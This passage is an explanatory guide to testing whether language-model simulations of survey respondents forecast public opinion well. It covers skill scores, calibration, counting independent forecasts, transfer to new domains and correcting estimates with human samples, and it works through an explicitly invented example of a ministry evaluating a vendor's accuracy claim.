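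A perfect system has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative score. For percentages and effects, the mean squared error is the RMSE squared. In Verasight's Senate test, the RMSE was 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 for the polling averages, so the simulation's skill was

$$1 - \frac{8.3^2}{6.4^2} = 1 - \frac{68.9}{41.0} \approx -0.68.$$

In other words, its squared error was 68% larger than that of the polls.

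Skill scores also penalise predictions that have the right direction but the wrong size. The model's predictions for the ministry's four letters had a correlation of 0.99 with the real effects but were twice as large. Their mean squared error was 25, compared with 25.5 for predicting no effect, so their skill was 0.02.

To find out whether the predictions need shrinking, a tester can fit the line

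$$\text{real effect} = a + b \times \text{predicted effect}.$$

Ideally $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. For the four letters $b$ is 0.51, so the ministry should roughly halve the predictions. It would have to test that correction on new letters, because a correction always looks good on the data used to calculate it.

### Count the independent forecasts

Suppose a company claims to be right 90% of the time, and a simple rule is right 80% of the time. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of mistaking luck for skill and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $p_0$ for the rule's hit rate and $p_1$ for the company's, they need

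$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

forecasts. Here that is (0.784 + 0.252)² / 0.1², or about 108. If the company were right only 82% of the time, the test would need about 3,100. Scoring the size of each error usually requires fewer forecasts than counting hits, because a hit rate treats a near miss and a disaster alike.

The formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated. Elections held on the same day fit this assumption poorly. Stevenson found that every miss of more than 5 points in the six toss-up races understated the Democrats. The Argument's *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model*, an election forecast, accounts for this by simulating errors that are correlated across demographic groups, within states and across the country.

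If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, Verasight's 14 races would be worth 14 / 7.5, or about two. Adding more races would hardly help, because even a thousand would be worth no more than two. The company would have to forecast other elections, in other years and countries.

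When outcomes are correlated, a forecaster can also score well by gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe one who thinks a presidential election is a toss-up but answers every question about the following year as if one candidate were certain to win. This forecaster has an even chance of failing badly or of beating everyone who gave honest probabilities, so if ten companies gambled this way, about five would look like excellent forecasters.

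### When a record carries over to a new domain

A model's value can vary greatly between questions. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure how much real data a conventional machine-learning program needs to predict as accurately as a language model. They gave the language model personas from a large American household survey. The program needed data from only about 20 people to match the language model at predicting hourly wages, but about 600 to match it at predicting home ownership. A company that tested its system only on home ownership would greatly overestimate its value for predicting wages.

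Even the direction of the error can differ between tasks. Smith found that simulations exaggerated group differences in opinion surveys, but Verasight's simulated voters understated them in its election forecast, so correcting for exaggeration would have made that forecast worse.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) trained economic theories and machine-learning methods on some groups of participants, then had each method predict how much money a different group would accept instead of a gamble. They divided each method's error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to the new group's own data. Excluding the best and worst 5% of results, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. When trained and tested on the same group,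 the machine-learning methods were slightly more accurate than the economic theories in most groups.

The difference almost disappeared when all the groups had faced the same gambles, so the flexible methods had trouble mainly with new questions rather than new people. None of the methods was a language model, so the exact figures don't apply to simulated respondents. But the result suggests that a company should test its system on new kinds of questions, and that repeating familiar questions with more people would give much weaker evidence.

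To justify applying its earlier results to a new domain, the company needs results from many domains that resemble the new one. Suppose it has tested the same system, unchanged, in 19 policy areas. If the next area is effectively a random draw from the same pool, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its error will be larger than all 19 earlier ones. With only four tested areas, the chance is 1 in 5. The calculation doesn't apply if the ministry chose the next area because nothing like it had happened before.

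Hullman and colleagues describe a way to draw test questions at random from the full set of questions a user cares about. Benjamin Manning and John Horton used it for economic games. The ministry could list 200 policy questions it may want to ask next year, draw 60 at random and put them to real people. It would use 30 to choose the best prompt and the other 30 to measure that prompt's accuracy. The measured accuracy would then be a fair estimate for the whole list, even if the model had memorised some of the answers. The estimate would not cover questions outside the list, such as one about an unforeseen hospital scandal.

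### Correct the forecast with human answers

High accuracy doesn't make it safe to use simulated answers uncorrected. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's yes-or-no labels were 90% accurate, but a statistical estimate made from them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to what the researcher is studying, for example if it slightly overstates donations by one party's supporters and understates the other's.

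The simplest remedy is to put the question to a small random sample of people, have the model predict the same people's answers, and add the average gap to the model's overall estimate:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \bar f_{\text{all}} + (\bar y_{\text{sample}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar f$ is the model's average and $\bar y$ is the human average. Suppose the model predicts 62% support for deemed consent in the whole population. In the sample, 51% of people support it, while the model predicts 61%. The corrected estimate is 62 + (51 − 61) = 52%.

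The correction removes the model's bias on average, but it can make the estimate less precise. If the predictions vary as much as the real answers do and correlate with them at 0.28, as in Dillion and colleagues' survey of family values, the variance of the corrected estimate is at least 44% higher than if the ministry had ignored the model. A tuned version avoids this by starting from the human average and giving the model a weight $\lambda$:

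$$\text{tuned estimate} = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the simple correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the model. The best weight here is about 0.28, which gives an estimate of 51 + 0.28 × (62 − 61), or 51.3%.

With the best weight, $n$ people and $N$ additional simulated ones, and a correlation of $\rho$ between predictions and individual answers, the variance falls by the fraction

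$$\rho^2 \times \frac{N}{n+N}.$$

However many people the ministry simulates, the simulations can reduce the variance of its survey estimate by at most $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real answers. With a correlation of 0.28, the limit is 0.078, or about 8%. If the ministry surveyed 400 people, that reduction would lower the standard error from 2.5 points to 2.4, as if it had surveyed 434 people without simulations.

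van Loon and Kanopka extend the method to experiments by correcting each group's average before subtracting one from the other. The model can also predict each person's answer both with and without the letter, so that differences between people partly cancel out. Their guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), works through a budget of $5,000, with human answers at $5 each and predictions at one cent. The best design uses 970 people and 7,500 additional simulated participants, and is about as precise as an experiment with 1,900 people. But the guide's data are invented, and its predictions have correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 with the outcomes, far above 0.28.

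Gains with real data have been smaller. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by David Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The predictions made the human data equivalent to at most 11,275 decisions. In a separate study of two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

The gains can be larger when the model has detailed text to work from. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, used GPT-4o-mini to compare the abstracts of scientific papers in a trial that measured citations. In one setting, the comparisons improved precision as much as enlarging the sample by nearly 50%. Comparisons were also useful when the model gave every case the same prediction. The model predicted that none of 1,003 defendants would reoffend, so the researchers asked it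 which of two defendants was more likely to reoffend and turned the answers into a risk score.

These methods require a sample from the population the ministry wants to know about. If only online volunteers answer, the correction will pull the estimate towards their opinions. The ministry must also be able to ask the question now, so it can correct an estimate of current support but not a forecast of the reaction to next year's scandal.

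### One claim, step by step

Crowdglass, an invented company, tells the health ministry that its simulated citizens "predict public reactions to policy with 90% accuracy". The ministry decides to test this claim before paying for a forecast about deemed consent. All the figures in this example are also invented.

1. **The ministry asks what the 90% means.** Crowdglass had looked back at 40 policy announcements and correctly predicted whether most adults would support the policy in 36 cases. But most adults had supported 32 of the 40 policies, so predicting "support" every time would have been right 80% of the time. A method that is right 80% of the time in the long run has about an 8% chance of scoring 36 or more out of 40. The announcements were also older than the model, which may have read about the reactions.

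2. **They agree on a new target.** Crowdglass will predict the percentage of adults who support each of 120 new policies, in a random-sample survey just after each announcement. The statistics office picks ten policies a month from the government's plans.

3. **Crowdglass seals its forecasts.** Before each announcement, it sends the office its prediction, the model version and the full prompt. The ministry submits the baselines on the same day. Nobody can withdraw a forecast.

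4. **The office scores every method after a year.** It calculates skill relative to the average support for past policies, which was 58%.

| Method | Right about the majority, out of 120 | RMSE, in points | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support for past policies | 96 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Nearest earlier poll, or the average if there was none | 101 | 11.5 | 0.33 |
| Crowdglass | 105 | 11.0 | 0.38 |
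| Average forecast of five civil servants | 102 | 10.5 | 0.44 |
| The same model, asked directly | 104 | 10.0 | 0.49 |

5. **The office checks how much the results could owe to chance.** Errors within the same month have a correlation of 0.1, so each month's ten forecasts are worth about five independent ones, and the whole year's are worth about 63. That is too few to show that Crowdglass's hit rate of 87.5% is really better than 80%. The test also can't show that the simulated citizens are worse than the direct question, but there is no sign that they are better, and the direct question costs a few cents.

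6. **The ministry looks at the policies most like its own.** Fifteen of the 120 were about medical ethics or religion. On these, Crowdglass had an RMSE of 17 points, compared with 14 for the average of past policies, which gives a skill of −0.47. Fifteen policies are too few to be sure, but they give the ministry no reason to trust the overall score on organ donation. None of the 120 forecasts was about what people did.

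7. **The ministry decides what to buy.** It turns down the simulation and pays for a survey of 400 adults about deemed consent, using the direct question to make the estimate slightly more precise. It also invites Crowdglass to submit a sealed forecast of how many people will file an objection in the first year. The ministry seals its own estimate, taken from the objection rate in a neighbouring country that has already changed its law. One result can't establish which method is better, but it would be the first entry in a record of predicting what people do.
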